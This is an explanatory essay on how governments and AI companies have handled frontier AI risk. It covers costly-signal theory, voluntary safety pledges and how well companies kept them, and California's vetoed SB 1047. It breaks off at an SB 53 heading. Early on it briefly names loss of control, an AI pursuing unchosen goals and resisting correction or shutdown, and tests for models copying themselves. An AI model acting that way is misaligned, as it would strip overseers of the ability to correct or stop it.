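# How governments have responded to frontier AI risk, and what their actions show about government and industry intentions

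## How an official action can be evidence of an intention

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws commonly identify these models by the computing power used to train them. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's frontier law sets its at 10²⁶. Since 2023 governments have responded to such models with pledges, statutes, vetoes, executive orders, export controls and procurement bans, and sometimes with recorded refusals to act. All of these are official actions, meaning things a public body does on the record.

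The officials who take these actions mostly cite three severe risks. The first is cyberattack, because a model that writes and runs software well can also find and exploit flaws in other people's systems. The second is that a model with expert knowledge of biology or chemistry could help someone build a weapon they could not have built alone. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not choose and they cannot correct it or shut it down.

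It is usually clear what a government did, but people disagree about why. Suppose a governor vetoes an AI safety bill and says in the veto message that the bill covers the wrong models. The bill's supporters suspect pressure from AI companies. Both could be right, and the veto alone doesn't show why the governor acted, because an official's justification for a decision is distinct from the motive behind it, and officials write down only the justification.

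Outsiders can look for evidence of intentions in many kinds of documents. Legislatures publish each version of a bill, so anyone can find out when a clause was removed. Veto messages and executive orders carry one official's signature. Comment letters to agencies drafting a rule show what each company or campaigner asked for. Lobbying filings in the United States list the client, the sum and the subject, but usually not what the lobbyist said. Budgets show whether a government funded what it announced. Court files contain sworn statements, in which lying can lead to prosecution, and sometimes internal emails that were not written for the public.

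Even the formal record has to be read with care. A common objection to it is that legislators misstate their preferences for strategic reasons. McNollgast's *Legislative Intent* uses the economics of information to work out how a court could still learn something from the record. *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (Nourse 2012) suggests, as rules of thumb, learning the legislature's procedures before reading its history and giving later decisions about the text more weight than earlier ones. On that approach, a strict first draft of an AI bill is evidence about its sponsor, while the enacted text is evidence about what a majority and the governor would accept.

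### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement whose speaker loses nothing if it proves untrue. As the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo describes the usual reasoning, if actors lose nothing by taking an action, those with good intentions and those with bad intentions could equally well take it, so it gives an observer no credible information about their plans.

Free signals can work for a while and then stop. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes online work platforms that let freelancers state, at no charge, how many hours a week they were available. Early on, workers who claimed high availability got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Later, researchers found that 88.6% of workers had listed themselves as available for 30 hours or more regardless of how busy they were, and those listed as "fully available"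 accepted invitations barely more often than the rest. Voluntary AI pledges could stop being informative in the same way once every company has signed one.

A costly signal is a statement or action that causes the sender a loss, either immediately or if the sender backs down. The main application of this idea to AI is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They count political and reputational losses as well as financial ones.

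Price alone is not enough, however. A signal informs when its benefit exceeds its cost for the sincere sender but not for the insincere one. If *B* is the benefit of being believed, the condition is:

cost to the sincere sender < *B* < cost to the insincere sender

Suppose two AI developers each value the public's trust at 10, and each can earn it by letting an outside body test its models before release. The first developer already tests carefully, so outside testing would cost it 6 in staff time and delay. The second does not, so it would have to build a testing programme in a hurry and risk an embarrassing result, at a cost of 15. The careful developer gains 4 by accepting the tests and the careless one loses 5, so only the careful one accepts, and an observer can tell them apart. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If testing cost both developers 6, both would accept, and if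 it cost both 15, neither would. In either case the observer could not tell them apart, even though in the first case both companies would have spent money on the tests.

The benefit can also differ between senders. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that a state with aggressive plans gains more from that reassurance than a peaceful one, because it needs to avoid a preventive war until it is ready to dominate. It will therefore make any up-front sacrifice that the peaceful state would make. In the example above, suppose trust is worth 20 to the careless developer, perhaps because it has more to hide from regulators. Subtracting its 15 for the tests leaves a gain of 5, so it accepts them along with everybody else.

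### Four ways to pay

International relations scholars long worked with two kinds of costly signal, which James Fearon set out in 1997. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) pointed out that the two kinds differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the final cost depends on the sender keeping its word. These two yes-or-no properties make four combinations, two of which had no name. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner adopted the four-part scheme, and the AI examples below are theirs.

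| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does the final cost depend on keeping the promise? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: only a sender who backs down pays | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investment in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, often repeatedly | No | Continuing checks on how data centres use AI chips |
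| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: a sender who follows through recovers some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

How well tying hands works depends on whether the audience will punish a broken promise. A minister who promises on television that the government will test every frontier model takes a political risk only if voters remember the promise and care about it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the breach seemed to benefit the country. Voters are more sympathetic to a pledge on AI safety, though they may not follow it closely.

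When a government builds a testing facility, the sunk cost shows that somebody wanted the facility. But the spending doesn't change the government's incentives afterwards, and it remains free to ignore every result the facility produces.

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it requires payments every year. Some installments are irrevocable because leaving would cost more than staying, but others depend on a future decision to keep paying. This distinction matters for anything with an annual budget. Ten years of promised funding for an AI testing institute is partly an installment cost and partly a promise that the next finance minister can break.

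A sender incurs reducible costs when it spends money now on something that is useful only if it later does what it said. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters are expensive, but they make a war less damaging, so they make a threat of war easier to believe. A developer that invests early in interpretable models recovers some of the money when it has to show a regulator why a model is safe, but much of the money is wasted if the developer drops its safety commitments.

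Most real signals mix these mechanisms, and a sender's motive can remain doubtful even when the cost is clear. In one of the CSET brief's three case studies, on companies that release large language models, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner discuss Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. They classify the decision as an installment cost. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said the decision lost the company the lead in consumer AI, though this is the sender's own account. A company that waited because its product was not ready would have lost the same customers, so the loss is good evidence of caution only if the model was ready to sell at the time.

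Quek tested whether people respond to costs as the theory requires in four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about Country X, which threatens war over a piece of territory, and learned that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale running up to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. For sunk costs, tied hands and installments, a cost of 2 made the threat no more credible than a cost of 0, while a cost of 10 made it much more credible. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step. The experiments measured belief and not whether the belief was correct, and a border dispute between two imaginary countries differs considerably from a fight over an AI statute. Still, the results suggest that a modest sacrifice may not make a government more credible.

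### Weighing an action with a likelihood ratio

The separating condition describes a clean case. In practice a worried official may fail to act, and a cynical one will occasionally pay a high price for appearances. What an observer can ask is how much more probable the action is under one account of the motive than under another. That number is the likelihood ratio, and it goes into a standard rule of probability:

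posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds an observer gives to one account over the other before seeing the action, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Perfect cheap talk has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. A signal that only sincere senders send has an infinite ratio. Nearly all government actions have ratios between these two extremes.

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts with even odds that a government is concerned about frontier AI rather than only wanting to look concerned. The government then signs a public pledge. The observer thinks a concerned government would sign with probability 0.9, and one that only wants to look concerned would sign with probability 0.8. Multiplying the even odds by the ratio 0.9 / 0.8 gives odds of 1.125 to 1, so the pledge raises the observer's probability that the government is concerned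 from 50% to about 53%.

Now suppose that the government gives a regulator binding power over developers and a budget to use it. The observer assigns this a probability of 0.5 if the government is concerned, since even concerned governments often fail to pass such laws, and 0.1 if it cares about appearances. The ratio is 5, so the probability of concern rises to 83%. The law is better evidence than the pledge, even though it is much less likely under both accounts, because the ratio between its two probabilities is larger.

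When a government does nothing, the two explanations to compare are that it is indifferent and that it is concerned but constrained, for example by a hostile legislature or a lack of money. Suppose the probability of inaction is 0.95 if the government is indifferent and 0.7 if it is concerned but constrained. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.36, and an observer who started at even odds would end at 58% for indifference, so inaction only weakly favors that explanation. People who treat a failure to legislate as proof that officials do not care are assigning a very low probability to constrained concern, and they should explain why constraints were not what stopped the officials.

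The inputs to this calculation are harder to settle than the arithmetic. Two observers can agree on every ratio and still reach different conclusions because they started with different probabilities. Someone who gave concern only a one-in-five chance would reach 22% after the pledge and 56% after the law. Repeated actions are also easy to overcount. Five independent pledges, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise even odds to 64%, but five pledges that ministers sign in the same week, under pressure from the same newspapers, provide closer to one pledge's worth of evidence than five.

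A ratio also compares only the accounts that someone included. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage describes governments as wanting to support AI innovation and prevent harm to their citizens at home. Abroad, they want AI to strengthen their national security without frightening other governments more than they intend to. A power to test unreleased models could serve any of these aims. A government might want it because it fears a biological attack or because it wants to see what its military could use, and the ratio of 5 in the example doesn't distinguish between these motives. An observer would need evidence that does, such as which agency runs the tests and what it does with a dangerous result.

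### Whose intention?

So far we have treated "the government" as a single person with a plan. Graham Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that most analysts make this assumption without noticing. He compared foreign policy to a chess game shown on a screen, where an observer sees the moves but not who makes them. The observer would naturally assume that one player is making the moves and trying to win. After several games, the observer might start to suspect that a loose alliance of organisations is playing, each moving its own pieces by routine. Or several players with different aims might share one side and bargain over every move. They might then move a rook to guard the palace, even though their side loses a knight and gains nothing else.

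Allison's bureaucratic politics model, in which policy results from bargaining within a government, fits AI policy well. One ministry funds a testing institute while another courts the companies the institute tests. Each ministry may be sincere, though an observer who treats the government as a single actor will call this hypocrisy.

The problem is more acute for legislatures. In his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'", Kenneth Shepsle concluded that legislative intent is "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression" (quoted in Lupia and McCubbins, *Lost in Translation*, 2005). His argument draws on the mathematics of voting. In an invented example of the difficulty, three equal blocs must choose between a strong AI law, a weak one and none.

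- Bloc A prefers strong, then weak, then none.
- Bloc B prefers weak, then none, then strong.
- Bloc C prefers none, then strong, then weak, because it thinks a weak law gives companies cover.

Two of the three blocs in the legislature prefer a strong law to a weak one, two prefer a weak law to none, and two prefer no law to a strong one, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the chair puts strong against weak first and then the winner against none, no law passes. If the first vote is weak against none, the strong law passes, and if it is none against strong, the weak law passes. The blocs' preferences are the same in each case, so "what the legislature wanted" depends on the order of the votes.

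Lupia and McCubbins think that Shepsle and others draw too strong a conclusion from this. The argument relies on Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a certain list of conditions for *every* logically possible set of preferences. The theorem would be true even if the conditions failed only for one very unusual set, so it does not show how often real legislatures have such preferences. Other results, on the instability of majority voting, assume that legislators are never uncertain about consequences and have unlimited resources for changing the law. Lupia and McCubbins argue that, with more realistic assumptions, an analyst can draw meaningful inferences about intent.

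Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, rejects Shepsle's reasoning but keeps most of the conclusion. He considers adding up individual attitudes irrelevant to what a group intends. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit even if most of its staff have never heard of the case, because its members have agreed to leave such decisions to the general counsel. He argues that members of Congress never made a comparable agreement to treat the views of a bill's sponsors as their own, so Congress as a body has few intentions beyond enacting the text. He recommends that judges keep talking about legislative intent as a useful fiction, asking what a single imaginary author of the statute would have meant. Manning, in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds scepticism about legislative intent among legal realists, pragmatists and several of their opponents.

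The fiction helps a judge decide what a law means. It is less useful for explaining why the law passed, because an imaginary author lacks real legislators' political motives, such as pleasing donors and winning re-election. For that purpose, it is safer to attribute intentions to people and to bodies with a chain of command. (Courts have separate tests for official motive, which come up in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.) One person decides on a veto, and the head of an agency answers for its orders. Doerfler's point about delegation also makes it more reasonable to attribute intentions to a company than to a parliament. With a statute, it is better to ask what the sponsor and the members who forced an amendment wanted, and who could have stopped the bill but chose not to.

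Intentions also change when people leave. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that a state's character stays fixed, but new officials arrive and existing ones change their aims. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was evidence about his administration. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and the two acts are better read as evidence about two administrations than as one government changing its mind.

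### Accidental signals and hidden costs

Some actions look like messages when nobody meant to send one. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives the example of a government that evacuates civilians out of prudence as a crisis worsens, and so appears to be preparing for war. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also announced that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo. Quek counts that evacuation as a reducible cost, which made the American threat more believable because it would have made a war less painful. The two evacuations would look much the same to an observer.

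If an AI testing institute goes six months without a director, commentators may treat the vacancy as evidence of the government's priorities when the cause could be a slow security clearance. Rosenstock (2023) warns in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that the content of a signal can differ from what the sender intended, and that the sender may have had no intention at all. Observers who forget this tend to treat every misleading signal as deceit. People are "hard-wired to assume intentionality where none exists", according to Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*.

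Secrecy produces the opposite error, in which a government makes a real sacrifice that outsiders never see. Officials may test a model in a classified facility, or send one company a private letter saying it needs an export licence. Publishing the details would make the signal stronger, but might also show an attacker what the model can do. CSET lists this tension between transparency and security among the trade-offs that any signalling policy must manage. Secrecy also makes inaction weaker evidence of indifference. If a concerned government would do much of its work out of sight, *apparent* inaction is nearly as likely under concern as under indifference. Raising its probability under concern from the earlier 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the probability of indifference from 58% to 51%, so the observer learns almost nothing from it.

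### Rules that suit the industry

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Writers usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase. Stigler claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Cash subsidies attract newcomers who want a share, so an established industry will often prefer rules that keep newcomers out. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

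An industry's gain from a rule does not show that the rule is bad or that the officials behind it were insincere. This matters for AI because every company that asks for regulation is suspected of seeking such a gain. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, took his example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because the closures remove their legal competition. "Bootleggers and Baptists" now refers to any coalition in which a public-spirited group and a self-interested one back the same rule for different reasons. Yandle added that regulators also like the Sunday law because it is easy to administer, so ease of enforcement may explain the shape of a rule better than either lobby does. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*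 (1999), he called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Later economists have mostly continued to ask Stigler's question but have given more moderate answers. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortions overwhelming, but denies that regulation is therefore always worse than the problem it addresses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Sam Peltzman's point that a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. For example, the United States requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which costs so much that established firms handle it far better than small innovators do.

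The fact that big companies supported a rule therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. They would support a rule that shut out their rivals, but they might equally support a sensible rule that they could afford to obey. Knowing how much influence the companies had would help, and researchers have tried to measure it from lobbying records and public comments, but the details of the rule can help more. Stigler studied the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where longer railway hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways, and where highways were better. Both private interests and public concern about road damage had shaped these limits. Texas and Louisiana also allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station,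 but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. A truck causes the same road wear however many stations it serves, so this clause is easily explained as a way to protect railways but not as a way to protect highways.

Anyone can apply the same test to an AI law by looking for a provision that its stated reason does not require. A rule that demanded the same paperwork from every developer would fit an intention to shut out new rivals fairly well. A rule that applies only above a high computing threshold fits that intention poorly because it exempts most start-ups, though a newcomer rich enough to train a frontier model would still have to comply.

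## Voluntary safety pledges compared with what companies did

In early 2023, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had a law written for frontier models. Both governments first asked companies for voluntary commitments, which are public pledges that no law enforces.

### What the companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team new models, which means having testers attack them to find dangerous behaviour. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack computer systems, or copy itself. The companies also promised to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model, and to publish a report that included the safety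 tests for each significant new release. The other commitments covered sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-made audio and images, studying social harms, and building AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Taken literally, this meant that a company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models without ever having to report on them. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

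The July pledges, published as the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), include no penalty and name no inspector. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that some of the commitments call for third-party oversight but do not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. A company that broke its pledge therefore risked only its reputation, which makes the pledges an example of what the CSET brief calls "tying hands."

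In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that the companies attending had agreed to independent testing of their next models and would work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI) to allow tests before deployment. A Politico story cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that, by late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-deployment tests had not yet given the institute access to run them.

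The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a more specific pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including nine that had already signed the White House list. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. In the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. This document would state which severe risks the company tests for and what it will do about them, and it had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

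That last promise could require a company to give up a product, which nothing on the White House list could do. But each company sets its own thresholds, and another clause allows its approach to "evolve" as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A company can therefore loosen a threshold it is about to cross and still claim to have kept its word. The Seoul text did add a public document with a due date, so outsiders could at least see which companies had delivered one.

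### OpenAI's request for licensing

Some companies were asking for more than pledges. In written testimony for a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" (Altman, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, 2023). A month later, OpenAI gave more detail in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency. It suggested that developers might register large training runs in advance and need a licence to build models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment, and computing providers might need licences too. OpenAI also saw a role for voluntary commitments "even before new laws are fully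 implemented". The White House announced some less than six weeks later.

Stigler's theory suggests an obvious motive, since a licence keeps newcomers out. The proposal only partly fits that motive, because it exempted most start-ups, and OpenAI, then the leading developer, would have been among the first to apply for a licence. But a rival trying to overtake GPT-4 would have needed a licence, which OpenAI never needed for GPT-4 itself. Asking for a licensing law also carried little risk, because Congress was nowhere near passing one.

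Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). The reversal casts doubt on the sincerity of his 2023 request, but it also fits poorly with the capture account, in which OpenAI wanted licences as a barrier to competitors. OpenAI had more serious rivals in 2025 than in 2023, so it would have had more reason to ask for licences. It may have changed its mind, or it may have adjusted to a new administration and a Senate committee chairman who were both hostile to regulation. Either way, his 2023 testimony was a poor guide to what OpenAI would support later.

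### How the signatories scored

The most thorough check on the White House pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., August 2025). The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording, and applied them to all sixteen companies. A company earned a point only if material it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

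The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 64% |
| Research societal risks | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
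| Red-team models | 35% |
| Build AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The paper's tables give Palantir full marks for protecting model weights, but its text gives the company zero. Without Palantir's points, the 23% falls to 17%, the figure in Wang and colleagues' abstract.

Some of these scores overstate how well the companies did. Half of the sixteen made no audio or image models and so met most of the marking commitment by default; the average among the eight that did make them was 84%. Every company got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. Those two were also the only companies that red-teamed for every risk on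 the White House list, although red-teaming was the first promise in the pledge. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

Other scores are probably too harsh. The companies had promised to protect their model weights, not to disclose how, and a detailed account could help a thief. A zero for weight security therefore means that the company published no proof, and does not show that it broke its promise. That excuse is much weaker for public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Only five of the sixteen (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published safety evaluations of their flagship models, though a company could reply that its flagship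 was never powerful enough to fall within the pledge's scope.

Companies' own accounts did little to show whether they had kept their pledges. Meta considered its information-sharing promise fulfilled because it had publicly released material about its models. Salesforce counted as compliance a programme that rewarded people for reporting security flaws, though the programme did not specify whether it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims.

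The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The early signers were mostly the companies with the largest AI operations, and the researchers guess that their business practices already matched the commitments better, so their higher scores don't necessarily mean they were more sincere. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. All sixteen companies made the same promise, but their scores ranged from 13% to 83%, so a signature alone was little evidence of how a company behaved.

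There doesn't seem to be a 2026 rescoring on the same rubric. The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and the grades are judgements, but anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework. Five of the seven graded companies that signed in Seoul had done so about sixteen months after the deadline, which was the Paris summit. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) and Mistral, which is based in Paris, had not.

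Companies that published frameworks have since softened them. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line, in some cases because competitors might not pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced some of its own binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. Anthropic published the change, as the Seoul pledge's clause on evolving approaches requires, so it is debatable whether the change broke the pledge.

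### What governments did about lapses

The best-documented dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2025 Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released the model without the safety report it had promised to the White House and in later pledges. Google later published one. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the activist group PauseAI, that accused the company of violating its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked its models. The spokesperson did not say when the institute did so, and a check after release would fall short of what ministers had announced at Bletchley. The White House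 and Seoul texts set no deadline for reports on individual models, so Google's late report was not clearly a breach.

In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments, and what it was doing to make all the signatories honour them. The minister Feryal Clark opened both answers, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) and *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), with the same sentence: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, was in discussions with the major developers. A concerned official without legal powers could have said little more about enforcement, but Clark could have said whether Google had complied, and she did not. A government that wanted to protect its relationship with developers would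 have answered in much the same way.

Governments also promised in Seoul to develop proposals on severe risks for discussion before the summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. By then the subject of the summits was changing. The Bletchley meeting was called the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in 2026. Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the Paris declaration. In a letter, the British minister Twycross (2025) explained that the declaration lacked "enough practical clarity" on global governance. That explanation is equally consistent with wanting a stronger text and with preferring not to stand apart from Washington.

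The summits' new names are weak evidence that governments in general stopped worrying about severe risks, because each host chooses its own agenda, and France and India had AI industries to promote. But the new names do mean that companies had no regular public event where someone would review each of their Seoul promises.

### A first step or a substitute for law

The pledges may have been a temporary measure while officials prepared binding rules. If so, the officials who collected them would have gone on to regulate the same subjects. The pledges may instead have taken the place of law. Officials would then cite them when people asked for legislation, and companies would favour regulation in general while resisting particular rules.

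The Biden administration's conduct fits the first reading fairly well. In July 2023 it called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. Such statements are easy to make, but the administration also acted. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) promised an executive order, and the following month Biden signed one that included mandatory requirements. The administration had also promised to pursue bipartisan legislation, but Congress passed no frontier AI law. The voluntary pledges were still formally in place after Trump revoked the order, so they became a substitute for federal rules, though the officials who negotiated them had probably not intended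 this. In 2026 the federal government again chose a voluntary arrangement, this time for testing models before release.

Britain seems to have used voluntary pledges more as a substitute for law. Late in 2023, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a UK parliamentary committee that no AI bill was coming that session and pointed to the government's spending on AI safety. In May 2024, Computer Weekly asked her department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Radmore reports in *Government responds on governance of AI* that the government later accepted that the most powerful models need a law and said it would consult on one. It has yet to pass one. The House of Commons science committee has since asked ministers whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient".

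OpenAI first supported licensing and later called it "disastrous," as we would expect if companies meant the pledges to substitute for a law. It is also possible that officials in Washington hoped for a law while some of the companies hoped the pledges would make one unnecessary.

It is harder to tell whether the pledges *delayed* legislation, because that depends on when a law would have passed without them. Congress has failed to pass technology laws on many subjects where no company had pledged anything, so the pledges aren't needed to explain its inaction on AI. The pledges may even have made it easier for states to legislate. By the time California and New York made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers, most of the leading American companies had already written one.

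## California and New York: how frontier AI bills changed before they were signed

The pledges left each company to decide how careful to be. California's legislature tried to turn some of them into legal duties in 2024, and New York's legislature followed in 2025. Both states ended up with laws that require much less than the strictest versions of the bills. The published drafts show which clauses were dropped, and letters from companies and trade groups sometimes show who wanted them removed.

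### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million worth of computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of his next bill, SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity safeguards and the ability to shut the whole system down before training a model. Before releasing the model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

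Developers would also have to hire outside auditors, and operators of large computing clusters would have to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance and set auditing standards. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat offence. Even for the cheapest covered model, a first offence could bring a $10 million fine.

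The shutdown duty applied only to models that a developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it did not cover copies of an open model that other people had downloaded. Still, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, reports experts' view that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

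In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It agreed that companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. But it objected to letting the state sue over a weak safety plan before any harm had occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied it to a product. It wanted companies to write their own plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Liability has a limit, since no company can pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

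Legislators accepted some of Anthropic's requests in August. They dropped plans for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. Some of the division's powers moved to the state's Government Operations Agency (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024). Legislators kept the checks on computing customers, the whistleblower protection for contractors and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, all of which Anthropic had asked them to change. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill now had "the potential to meaningfully improve our ability to prevent serious risks", but it still had concerns about the auditing rules.

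The amendments did not satisfy other critics. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, had told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the U.S. lead in technology. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the changes but still saw "substantial problems". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that its rules were premature and duplicated federal work (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill 41 to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

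Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He did not dispute the danger, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing. He was also open about his concern for the industry, noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

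### SB 53 gains and loses an audit

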